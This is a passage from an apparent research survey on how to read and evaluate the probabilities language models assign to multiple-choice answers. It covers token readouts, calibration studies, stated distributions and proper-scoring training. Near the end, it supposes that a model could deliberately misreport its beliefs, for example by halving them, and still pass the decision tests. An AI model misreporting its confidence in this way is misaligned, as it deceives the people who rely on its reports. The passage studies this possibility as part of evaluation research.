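A better test offered one very popular name, two obscure names and "None of the above", which was the correct answer. The models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the correct option 11%, which leaves an average of 27.5% for each obscure name. Popularity therefore had a moderate effect on their choices. If a model gives a famous name a probability of 0.3, an evaluator can't assume that the model has a reason to think the name is correct.

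A low probability is just as hard to interpret. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested decision models on lists with two or more correct choices. The most probable correct choice beat the least probable one by 55 to 74 percentage points on average. In 36% to 60% of the lists, some correct choice received less than an even share. An evaluator applying the Coombs cutoff of 1/k would conclude that the model had ruled out that choice, though the model might well have accepted it if the list had not included a better one.

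### When the first token is not the answer

The letter readout assumes that a model's first token is its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this fails. In first-token misalignment, the reply starts with something other than an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". In first-token misinterpretation, the first token matches an option letter but isn't the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

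Counting the word "A" as the answer A can badly distort a normalized distribution when the answer letters have little probability. Suppose a model has no preference among four options and gives each letter a probability of 0.02 as an answer, plus 0.02 to "A" as the first word of a sentence. The normalized probability of A is then 0.04/0.10, or 0.40, instead of 0.25.

Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid answer letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. When Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the letters, the model still got 63.1% of questions right, so those probabilities were informative even when the model was unlikely to start with a letter. Their remedy, prefilling, is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and read the letter probabilities after it. This raised the share of valid first tokens to 99.3% and accuracy to 68.4%.

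Prefilling also improved most of the calibration scores, but it didn't fully solve the problem. It raised the share of valid first tokens from Phi-4 on MMLU from 10.7% to only 41.2%. If a model's distribution changes when the phrase is added, the evaluator also needs a reason to call either distribution the model's belief.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared the letter readout with the answers human readers saw in 1,000 written replies from eight small models. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and here has a maximum of 100. Kappa was 94.1 when the prompt fixed the answer format and 74.7 when the model could reply freely.

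### Option order and letters

Models often favour certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) divides this bias into how often a model's choice changes when the options are reordered, and how unevenly those unstable choices are distributed across the letters. It also describes tests on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, the models got too many questions right for the bias to show.

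A common way to correct for a model's preference for certain letters is to ask each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and then average each option's probabilities. Suppose a model that doesn't know the answer always gives 0.4 to the option labelled A and 0.2 to each of the others. After rotation, every option averages 0.25, as it should.

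The average can hide instability, though. An option may average 0.5 because it gets 0.5 in every order, or because it gets 0.97 in two orders and 0.03 in the other two. In the second case, the model is confident about the option in each run, so evaluators should also report how much the probabilities vary between orders.

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) gave all the options the same label and had the model write out its chosen answer in full. This cut the variance in accuracy between orderings to about a third, with only a small drop in average accuracy. But it also removed the distinct letters, so the distribution over options can no longer be read simply from the letters' token probabilities.

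### What post-training changes

Post-training, which trains a base model to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer, tends to make letter probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) attributes this finding to several earlier studies, including *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), and compares base and post-trained versions of six newer models on MMLU. The last column of the table shows each post-trained model's error rate, which is the calibration error it would have if it were completely certain of every answer.

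| Model | Base version | Post-trained, in chat format | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Accuracy and calibration error both rose in every case. The chat format added an average of only 0.027 to the calibration error, compared with 0.131 from post-training. Both Gemma models and the smaller Qwen model come close to the values in the last column, so they must have put nearly all their probability on one letter most of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they counted the probabilities of all four options, but a model that was always certain would then have a calibration error of only half its error rate. The published figures therefore seem to cover only the chosen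 option.

If post-training only multiplied the differences between scores by the same constant on every question, evaluators could recover the original distribution by dividing every score by that constant. For example, multiplying the hesitant respondent's scores by 5 raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.93, and dividing them by 5 brings it back to 0.50. But if post-training also changes the order of the lower options, or increases the differences more on some questions than on others, dividing by a single constant won't recover the original distribution.

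When a model reasons before answering, the evaluator must also decide when to measure the letter probabilities. Measured before the reasoning, they reflect a quick guess that the model may abandon, and measured after it, they mostly repeat the conclusion the model has just written. Molfese and colleagues exclude letter probabilities from their chain-of-thought tests because the method can't handle free-form reasoning.

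Evaluators can't read a distribution this way from many commercial models. Abdallah and colleagues note that most closed models don't provide token probabilities through their APIs, so they judged those models by their final answers.

### Producing an answer and believing it

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that the probability of producing an answer is different from the probability that the answer is true, and that the two will often differ in a good model. This objection would apply even to a perfect readout of the token probabilities.

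Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model continuing a story about a coin toss should output "heads" as often as people write it in such stories, which may have little to do with this coin's bias. A model predicting the next toss should always output "heads", which is right 60% of the time. If it instead chose "heads" at random 60% of the time and "tails" otherwise, it would be right only 52% of the time. A model reporting the coin's bias should output "60%". The same knowledge leads to three different output distributions, and only the third task requires the model to give the probability of heads.

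The hesitant respondent would also get more answers right by always choosing A (50%) than by drawing answers at random in proportion to their beliefs (36.5%). If training gives a model one point for each correct answer, its average reward is Σpᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability that the model writes option i and pᵢ is the probability that option i is correct. This is the expected score under the linear rule, so such training pushes the model to put all its probability on its best guess.

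Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best new distribution is proportional to the old probability times e^(pᵢ/β). If the model starts with the hesitant respondent's honest probabilities and β is 0.1, its probability of writing A rises from 0.50 to 0.92 and its probability of writing B falls from 0.30 to 0.07, even though its information about the question has not changed.

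Wagner and Abend conclude that what researchers call overconfidence in post-trained models is often a category error, because there was no reason to expect the two probabilities to match. They prefer to have models write out their probabilities, although they acknowledge that these are often poorly calibrated too.

### Why a base model's probabilities can be calibrated

The argument about best guesses is weaker for base models, which learn from the logarithmic score. That score is strictly proper, so it rewards a model for spreading its probability when it can't tell which token comes next. In text with quiz questions and answers, the token after "Answer:" is usually the right letter, so a good prediction of that token is also a good estimate of which option is correct.

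*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to answers of more than one token. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would improve the model's average logarithmic score by at least 0.03 bits per question. If the model can learn such a simple correction, training should already have made it. This works only if the model can in effect predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

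The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and that calibration can fail after post-training or when the model writes out its reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. The researchers proved one step of their argument in full and weaker versions of the other two, so much of the support for the theory comes from the experiments.

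This is good evidence that token probabilities can track the chance of being right. It doesn't contradict Wagner and Abend on post-trained models, since both papers expect a mismatch there. It also doesn't address their concern about biased text. They cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

The calibration results mainly concern the most probable answer. A base model could be right on half of the questions where it gives its top option a probability of 50%, and still divide the other 50% badly among the remaining options. To measure partial knowledge, an evaluator would need to check whether options given 30% are correct 30% of the time, and likewise for options given 5%.

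### Sampling many answers

When token probabilities are unavailable, or when the model reasons before answering, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 50 of 100 runs end in A, 30 in B, 15 in C and 5 in D, the counts match the hesitant respondent's distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues use this method for free-form answers and have another model group replies that mean the same thing.

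The counts also show disagreement between runs, which a single reading of the token probabilities after the reasoning would miss. Each line of reasoning contributes to the counts in proportion to how often the model follows it.

The method needs many runs to measure the less likely options, which matter most for elimination. An option with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of never appearing in 10 runs and a 0.6% chance of never appearing in 100. If the evaluator records its probability as zero and it is the correct answer, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Agreement between a few runs is also weak evidence that an answer's probability is close to 1. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) draws five answers per question to test whether reasoning models repeat their errors too consistently for a majority vote to correct them. A model that gives one answer in 80% of runs will give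 it in all five about a third of the time.

The counts also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, so the hesitant respondent's 0.50 on A becomes 0.68 if the model answers with a single letter. Even at a temperature of 1, a model asked for outputs that follow a particular distribution may not produce that distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, report that models often fail at this, though extra training improved the results in 12 models.

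More runs give a better estimate of what the model tends to produce, but they don't measure what it believes. Answers may vary because the model is in doubt about the question or because it makes careless slips in its reasoning. Identical answers may come from knowledge, from misinformation, or from a policy of always giving the best guess. If both followed that policy, the hesitant respondent and the near-certain one would each answer A 100 times out of 100.

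## Asking models to state a distribution

Wagner and Abend prefer written probabilities, which evaluators can get even from commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities and from models that reason before they answer. Evaluators still have to check whether the written probabilities are accurate and whether those for the less likely options add information.

### Three prompts

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares three ways of asking. Each prompt tells the model to reason step by step and finish with JSON.

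| Prompt | Request | Hesitant respondent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence | One answer and the probability that it is correct | A: 0.5 |
| Top two | The two best guesses, with a probability for each | A: 0.5, B: 0.3 |
| Full distribution | A probability for every option, adding up to 1 | A: 0.5, B: 0.3, C: 0.15, D: 0.05 |

The top-two prompt does not ensure that the two probabilities sum to at most 1. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave 0.95 to its best guess and 0.35 to its second, for a total of 1.30.

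The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA and MedXpertQA, two medical tests of which the second is much harder, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Two further tests had no listed options: HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and MedCaseReasoning, which asks for a diagnosis. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. These are the averages for two of them over the three multiple-choice tests, with the chosen-answer Brier score:

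| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Discrimination (area under the ROC curve) | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Single confidence | 0.720 | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | Top two | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1 | Full distribution | 0.714 | 0.760 | 0.163 | 0.136 |
| Qwen3-4B | Single confidence | 0.535 | 0.658 | 0.426 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-4B | Top two | 0.545 | 0.655 | 0.392 | 0.393 |
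| Qwen3-4B | Full distribution | 0.545 | 0.670 | 0.247 | 0.202 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the better Brier scores come from better confidence estimates. A longer prompt that told models to consider alternatives and list their uncertainties, but asked for only one confidence, did not bring the same improvement. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gained less. Its average Brier score over all five tests fell from 0.192 to 0.160.

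The averages don't show how much of the gain comes from one test. The next table adds a reference score, obtained by giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence on every question.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Single confidence, Brier | Full distribution, Brier | Constant confidence, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | MedQA | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 0.802 | 0.172 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
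| GPT-4.1 | MedXpertQA | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.309 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3-4B | MedQA | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3-4B | MedXpertQA | 0.172 | 0.789 | 0.395 | 0.142 |

MedXpertQA accounts for 83% of GPT-4.1's improvement and 74% of Qwen3-4B's. Both models were so overconfident there that almost anything that lowered their confidence would have helped. Even with the full distribution, they did worse than the constant reference, which has the advantage of using an accuracy the models couldn't have known. On MMLU-Pro, though, both models beat the reference, which was possible only because their confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

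### Normalization and "None of the above"

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. When they dropped the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, GPT-4.1's Brier score on the multiple-choice tests rose from 0.163 to 0.236 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.247 to 0.393. Under the requirement, a model that has given 0.95 to one option must lower that probability to give another option 0.35.

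Software can impose the same constraint afterward by dividing each number by the total, which would turn 0.95 and 0.35 into 0.73 and 0.27. On average, this worked slightly better than having the model make the numbers sum to 1, with Brier scores of 0.159 for GPT-4.1 and 0.199 for Qwen3-4B. But the whole advantage came from MedXpertQA. On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, both models scored better when they adjusted the numbers themselves, so reasoning about how to divide the probability seems to help beyond the arithmetic.

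For questions without listed options, the prompt calls for fewer than five candidate answers and always includes "None of the above". Without that entry, a model that can produce only one candidate has to give it a probability of 1. Removing the entry raised Qwen3-4B's Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.336 to 0.585. GPT-4.1's score rose only from 0.208 to 0.241 on HotpotQA and didn't change on MedCaseReasoning.

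### Where a full distribution does worse

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, stating the full distribution lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its Brier score from 0.240 to 0.298. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because a mathematical derivation leads to one answer and leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Extra training brought accuracy back to 74.0% and lowered the Brier score to 0.201.

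Strong models can also lose calibration on easy questions. On MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 answered about 88% of the questions correctly with either prompt, but its calibration error rose from 0.029 with a single confidence to 0.096 with a distribution. GPT-5-mini's error roughly doubled, from 0.042 to 0.081. If a prompt lowers confidence everywhere, it will help most where a model is overconfident and hurt where the model is already well calibrated.

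### Too sure on hard questions, too doubtful on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study, committing to an analysis plan before collecting the results. They tested 11 models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The models' average confidence in their favoured answers was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right.

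That average combines overconfidence and underconfidence. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, its confidence was 79% and its accuracy 93%. o3 was slightly less confident than GPT-4o on the logic puzzles, at 82%, but got 97% right. The logic results come from just 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model answered in a readable form.

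Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect and have long observed it in people. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty is enough to produce it. For example, someone who writes 80% on every question will be overconfident on a test where they get 40% right and underconfident on one where they get 95% right.

We can't tell how confident a model should have been on any particular ordinary question. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which the true probability is known. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers use US government life tables to calculate the chance of dying at each age, then add up the chances for the ages within the model's range. For example, if a model predicts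 78 with a margin of 5 years, the correct confidence is the probability of dying between 73 and 83.

Narrowing the margin makes the task harder without changing anything else. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Across all the questions, the correlation between confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty because its confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. The models that did not reason at length gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their replies.

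Some models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in 22% of the replies, and in about 71% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard–easy effect remained in the replies without these signs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gave only 35 and 45 such replies, too few to show how well they judge probabilities they haven't memorized.

### Newer models on ConfidenceBench

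*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models but collects only one confidence level per question. Its 200 unpublished four-option questions are split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. A human volunteer with internet access had one minute per question.

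| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The paper emphasizes that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of a blind guesser, but respondent P's score showed that this is a poor baseline for chosen-answer scores. By the last column's standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was about as good as a constant confidence, and only Flash-Lite's was much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same Brier score as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with lower accuracy because it gained more from its confidence.

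The unanswerable questions make good discrimination easier, since a model only has to recognize the type of question and write 25%. The best models did this, but their guesses were right far more than 25% of the time, presumably because something in the options gave away the answer.

### Comparing stated and token probabilities

Studies disagree about whether stated or token probabilities are the better guide to correctness. Wang and colleagues measured the probability of the answer's tokens after the model's reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, this gave a Brier score of 0.261, about the same as a single stated confidence (0.250) and worse than a full distribution (0.174). For Mistral 3.2 on the same benchmark, the best method was to ask the model whether its own answer was true and measure the probability of the token "True". Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually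 somewhat better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models where they could compare the two, but they caution that they measured the token probabilities after the reasoning.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that whether stated confidence or token probability discriminates better can depend on the prompt used to read the token probability. Kim and Kang took short answers that five open models had written along with a stated confidence, held both fixed, and measured each answer's token probability after different prompts. After the bare question, the token probability averaged 0.149 and its discrimination was 0.568, compared with 0.702 for the stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and its discrimination was 0.757.

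Most of this change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Without that instruction, a chat model may answer in a full sentence, which lowers the probability of a two-word reply even if any sentence it wrote would contain the same answer.

A second complication is that calibration error depends on the difficulty of the test. An average score of 0.149 is closer than 0.732 to the accuracy of a model that gets 30% of the answers right, but 0.732 is closer if the model gets 70% right. When Kim and Kang switched prompts, a different method had the lower calibration error in 8 of 20 combinations of model and test, and a different method had the better discrimination in 8 of the 20.

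The comparison is much more stable when models see lettered options and answer with a letter. In that setting, the prompt never changed which method discriminated better, and it clearly changed which was better calibrated in only one case out of ten. Both multiple-choice prompts asked for a letter only or a letter with a probability, so neither left the model free to start a sentence.

These studies compare one number per answer, whereas Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compare whole distributions. They used questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries for their opinions. They asked three open models either to answer as a typical respondent from a given country or to state how the country's answers would be distributed. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest token probability differed from the most likely option in the stated distribution.

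Stated distributions came closer than token distributions to the real survey results, mainly because their spread was more realistic. On a scale where 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread, the average entropy of the human answers was 0.77. The stated distributions were a little too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token distributions were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The top option was about equally close to the most common human answer in both kinds of distribution.

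A close match in shape can also be misleading. When no country was named, one model's stated distributions matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being almost evenly spread, so a flat distribution matches it without any knowledge of Mongolia.

The 37% can't be read as the rate of disagreement on exam questions, because opinion questions have no right answer and asking a model to simulate one person differs from asking it to describe a population. It does show that one of these distributions can't simply be substituted for the other.

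### Training on proper scores

Instead of only prompting for honest probabilities, developers can reward them. Wang and colleagues use a reward that they credit to Damani and colleagues:

r = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the chosen answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

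The expected score is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore scores best by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and reporting that probability honestly. The y at the start of the formula removes the Brier penalty's incentive to choose an unlikely answer. The hesitant respondent would score 0.25 on average by choosing A, but only 0.0025 by choosing D.

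In the distribution version, c is the probability the model gives its top option, and any reply whose probabilities don't add up to 1 gets −1. After training, Qwen3-4B's average Brier score on the multiple-choice tests was 0.340 with a single confidence, 0.283 with the top-two prompt and 0.228 with a full distribution. The full distribution also did best before training, by a wider margin.

This reward doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options. A developer who cares about that division could replace (c − y)² with the Brier score over all the options. An honest report would still maximize the expected reward, since it gets the best expected Brier score and ranks the most likely answer first.

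Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, applies proper scoring to the answers a model samples instead of the probabilities it writes. Reasoning training usually gives one point for a correct final answer, so the expected reward is q(a\*), the probability that the model produces the correct answer a\*. Fan splits this reward into two parts:

q(a\*) = ½[2q(a\*) − Σq(a)²] + ½Σq(a)².

The bracketed term is a Brier score reversed so that higher is better. The last term grows whenever the model concentrates its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a model samples answers with the hesitant respondent's probabilities and A is correct, the bracketed term is 0.3175 and the last term is 0.1825, for a total of 0.5.

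The second term is harmful when a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart. Suppose the usual method gives the right answer on 70% of similar-looking problems but fails on the other 30% because they contain a catch. Ordinary training pushes the model toward giving the usual answer every time. The Brier part alone would keep the split at 70 to 30, so the model could still find the rarer answer if it tried several times.

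When Fan tested GRPO, a common training method, on a small Qwen model, single-attempt accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. The accuracy of a majority vote over 16 attempts fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.8%, so most of the gain came from answering more consistently. Fan proposes training mainly on the Brier part and restoring the second term near the end, but has tested this only in simulations. In one simulation, 95.8% of problems were solved at least once in 16 attempts with the new method, compared with 86.6% with GRPO, but single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower at the standard sampling temperature. If the method works on real models, counts of sampled answers should become a better measure of partial knowledge.

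### Do the lower probabilities carry information?

Asking for a full distribution could make a model's confidence in its top answer more accurate without giving us any information about the other answers. The improvement may come only from the model having to move some probability off its top answer, and it could put that probability anywhere.

Wang and colleagues' main results can't settle this, because they score only the chosen answer. An appendix gives the full Brier score for Qwen3-4B. On MedXpertQA it was 1.190, worse than the score of 0.9 for giving ten options 10% each. A fairer comparison keeps the model's top probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other options. We can calculate that score from the published figures. If W is the share of questions where the top option is wrong, B is the chosen-answer Brier score and k is the number of options, an even spread gives a full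 Brier score of

B + W − (W − B)/(k − 1).

For respondent P, with B = 0.21, W = 0.3 and four options, this gives 0.48, as before. The table assumes four options for MedQA and ten for the other two tests.

| Test | Untrained: even spread | Untrained: model's own split | Trained: even spread | Trained: model's own split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.454 | 0.452 | 0.430 | 0.435 |
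| MedXpertQA | 1.175 | 1.190 | 1.134 | 1.124 |

The model's own split did slightly better than an even spread in three cases and slightly worse in the other three, so the published scores provide no evidence that this model's probabilities for the lower options were useful. The calculation assumes that the paper computed both kinds of score from the same replies, and it covers only one small model. A larger model might distribute probability among the lower options more sensibly.

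In one of the paper's sample replies, the model chose some of its probabilities to make the total 1. On a question with nine options, it gave its top four 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, in an order that followed from reasons in the text. It first gave each of the other five 0, then 0.05, which brought the total to 1.15, and finally 0.02, because that made the total exactly 1.

Two other results also suggest caution. Kim and Kang had models rate supplied answers, and the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. They rated answers taken from unrelated questions much lower, so they could dismiss absurd options but barely distinguished the correct answer from plausible wrong ones. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, how likely a single statement was. Requesting five weighted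 estimates instead of one made extreme answers less common in all 15 set-ups. The models had no rival answers to consider, so asking for several numbers can by itself moderate a model's confidence. Part of this effect is automatic, since an average of five estimates is extreme only if nearly all of them are.

A direct test would score each stated distribution three times with the top probability unchanged: as the model wrote it, with the remainder spread evenly over the other options, and with the remaining probabilities shuffled at random among those options. If the hesitant respondent's beliefs are accurate, the expected full Brier scores are 0.635, 0.667 and 0.698, where lower is better. If a model's own numbers score better than the shuffled ones, the model has some information about the lower options. If they also score worse than the even spread, the model has exaggerated the differences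 between those options.

The evaluator should also count how often the second-ranked option is correct when the top option is wrong. With four options, a random second choice would be correct one time in three, while the hesitant respondent's would be correct 60% of the time. This count depends only on the order of the options, so it can reveal partial knowledge even when the probabilities are poorly scaled.

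For a respondent like the hesitant one, 1,000 questions would be enough, since the expected advantage of 0.032 over an even spread would be about seven times its standard error. Michael and colleagues have collected a probability for every option on three of their tests, so they could run this analysis without querying a model again. Their science questions would add little, because most models got at least 95% of them right, leaving few errors to examine. The 86 logic puzzles are more promising, since seven of the 11 models got fewer than half of them right, but a firm answer would require a larger set of hard questions with plausible distractors.

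## Whether stated beliefs match what models do

A good Brier score shows that a model's stated probabilities fit the correct answers, but it doesn't show that they match the model's beliefs. Nobody can observe those beliefs directly, so researchers compare the model's reports with its decisions, such as whether it answers or abstains, and with its internal activity.

### Sincere reports and calibrated reports

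Imagine 100 patients, 30 of whom have a disease. One model has learned from outdated text that the disease is common in such patients. It gives each patient a 60% probability of having the disease and recommends treatment accordingly. Its reports match the beliefs it acts on, but they are badly calibrated.

Another model writes 30% for every patient, which is perfectly calibrated because 30 of the 100 are ill. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses the disease in 20 patients, of whom 16 are ill, compared with only 14 of the other 80. The model could evidently tell many of the patients apart, but it didn't reflect this in the probabilities it gave. An evaluator who checked only calibration would prefer this model, although its probabilities are a poorer guide to how it makes decisions.

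### Testing a report against a decision

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal test. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about a patient's illness, then knowing the model's decision as well shouldn't help anyone predict the illness. Two patients about whom the model has the same belief should be equally likely to get a diagnosis.

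The model that wrote 30% for everyone fails the test. Predicting illness from its reports alone gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who also knows its decisions can predict 0.8 for the diagnosed patients and 0.175 for the rest, which cuts the error by 30%, to 0.1475. If 6 of the 20 diagnosed patients and 24 of the other 80 had been ill, the rate would have been 30% in both groups, and knowing the decisions would not have reduced the error. The model that wrote 60% could pass, because the test doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate.

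Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real records, while the tasks on fever and crying in children used cases drawn from probability models built by a paediatrics expert. The researchers gave each language model 200 cases, five times each. In one conversation, they asked for the probability of the condition. In another, they asked whether the model could make a diagnosis and which one it would give if it had to choose. They turned these replies into three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

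All 16 combinations of model and task failed, meaning the decisions contained statistically significant extra information about the patient's condition. The table shows how much the decisions reduced the error in predicting the condition. A negative figure means adding the decision made the predictions slightly worse.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
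| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

The average reductions were small for the stronger models, except on heart disease, where all of them had larger reductions. Only 8 of the 16 reductions were clearly above zero. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help the models pass, which fits the example of the calibrated model that left information out.

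A model can fail this test without hiding anything. Suppose its belief is 27% for one patient and 33% for another, but it reports 30% for both and diagnoses only the second. The decision would then give information about the model's belief that was lost in rounding. Random variation has a similar effect. If the stated number changes from run to run, a single report is a noisy measurement of the model's belief, and the decision provides another measurement. Averaging the five reports for each patient before running the test would show how much of the extra information comes from this noise.

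### When decisions should change

A model could pass the first test by stating random numbers and making random decisions, since neither would depend on the patient. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether decisions change in the right direction as the stated probability rises.

Suppose a model can only diagnose a condition or rule it out. It diagnoses 10% of patients when it states a 20% probability of illness, half of them when it states 50%, and 40% of them when it states 80%. If it were acting on those probabilities, it wouldn't diagnose fewer patients at 80% than at 50%. When the model can also defer, its choices are harder to judge because nobody knows how it values deferral. The researchers' software therefore searches for values of the three actions under which the choices shift steadily, as the stated probability rises, toward actions that are worth more if the patient is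 ill. A model fails the test only if no such values exist.

Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear steady shift, and six were compatible with either a shift or no change. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed, by 0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1. Stated probabilities therefore seem connected to what these models do, though those probabilities leave out some information.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two tests cover everything an evaluator can check from such data without knowing the model's goals. Passing both shows only that some reasonable decision-maker who sincerely held the stated beliefs could have acted the same way. They point out that a model could pass both and still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

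For example, a model that reported half of every probability it believed would pass both tests. Its reports would lose no information, since doubling them recovers the beliefs, and its decisions would still shift in the right direction. If its beliefs were accurate, a calibration check would show that the stated probabilities were too low, because conditions given 30% would occur 60% of the time. But the check couldn't show whether the model had misreported its beliefs or sincerely underestimated the risk. Seeing the model diagnose a condition it had given 30% wouldn't tell us which either, since a model that really believed 30% might still make the diagnosis to avoid missing an illness.

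Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily give more coherent probabilities. For example, if half of a group smoke and a model puts the risk at 40% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, it should put the risk at 30% for someone whose smoking status isn't given. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did.

The diagnosis tasks had only two states, ill or not ill, so they don't test the lower probabilities in a four-option distribution. An evaluator could extend the test by having a model state a distribution and, in a separate conversation, cross out options. Among options given 15%, those the model crosses out should be correct as often as those it keeps.

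### Whether internal confidence causes abstention

A model's confidence and decisions could be correlated because both depend on how hard the question is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's confidence directly and see whether its decisions changed too.

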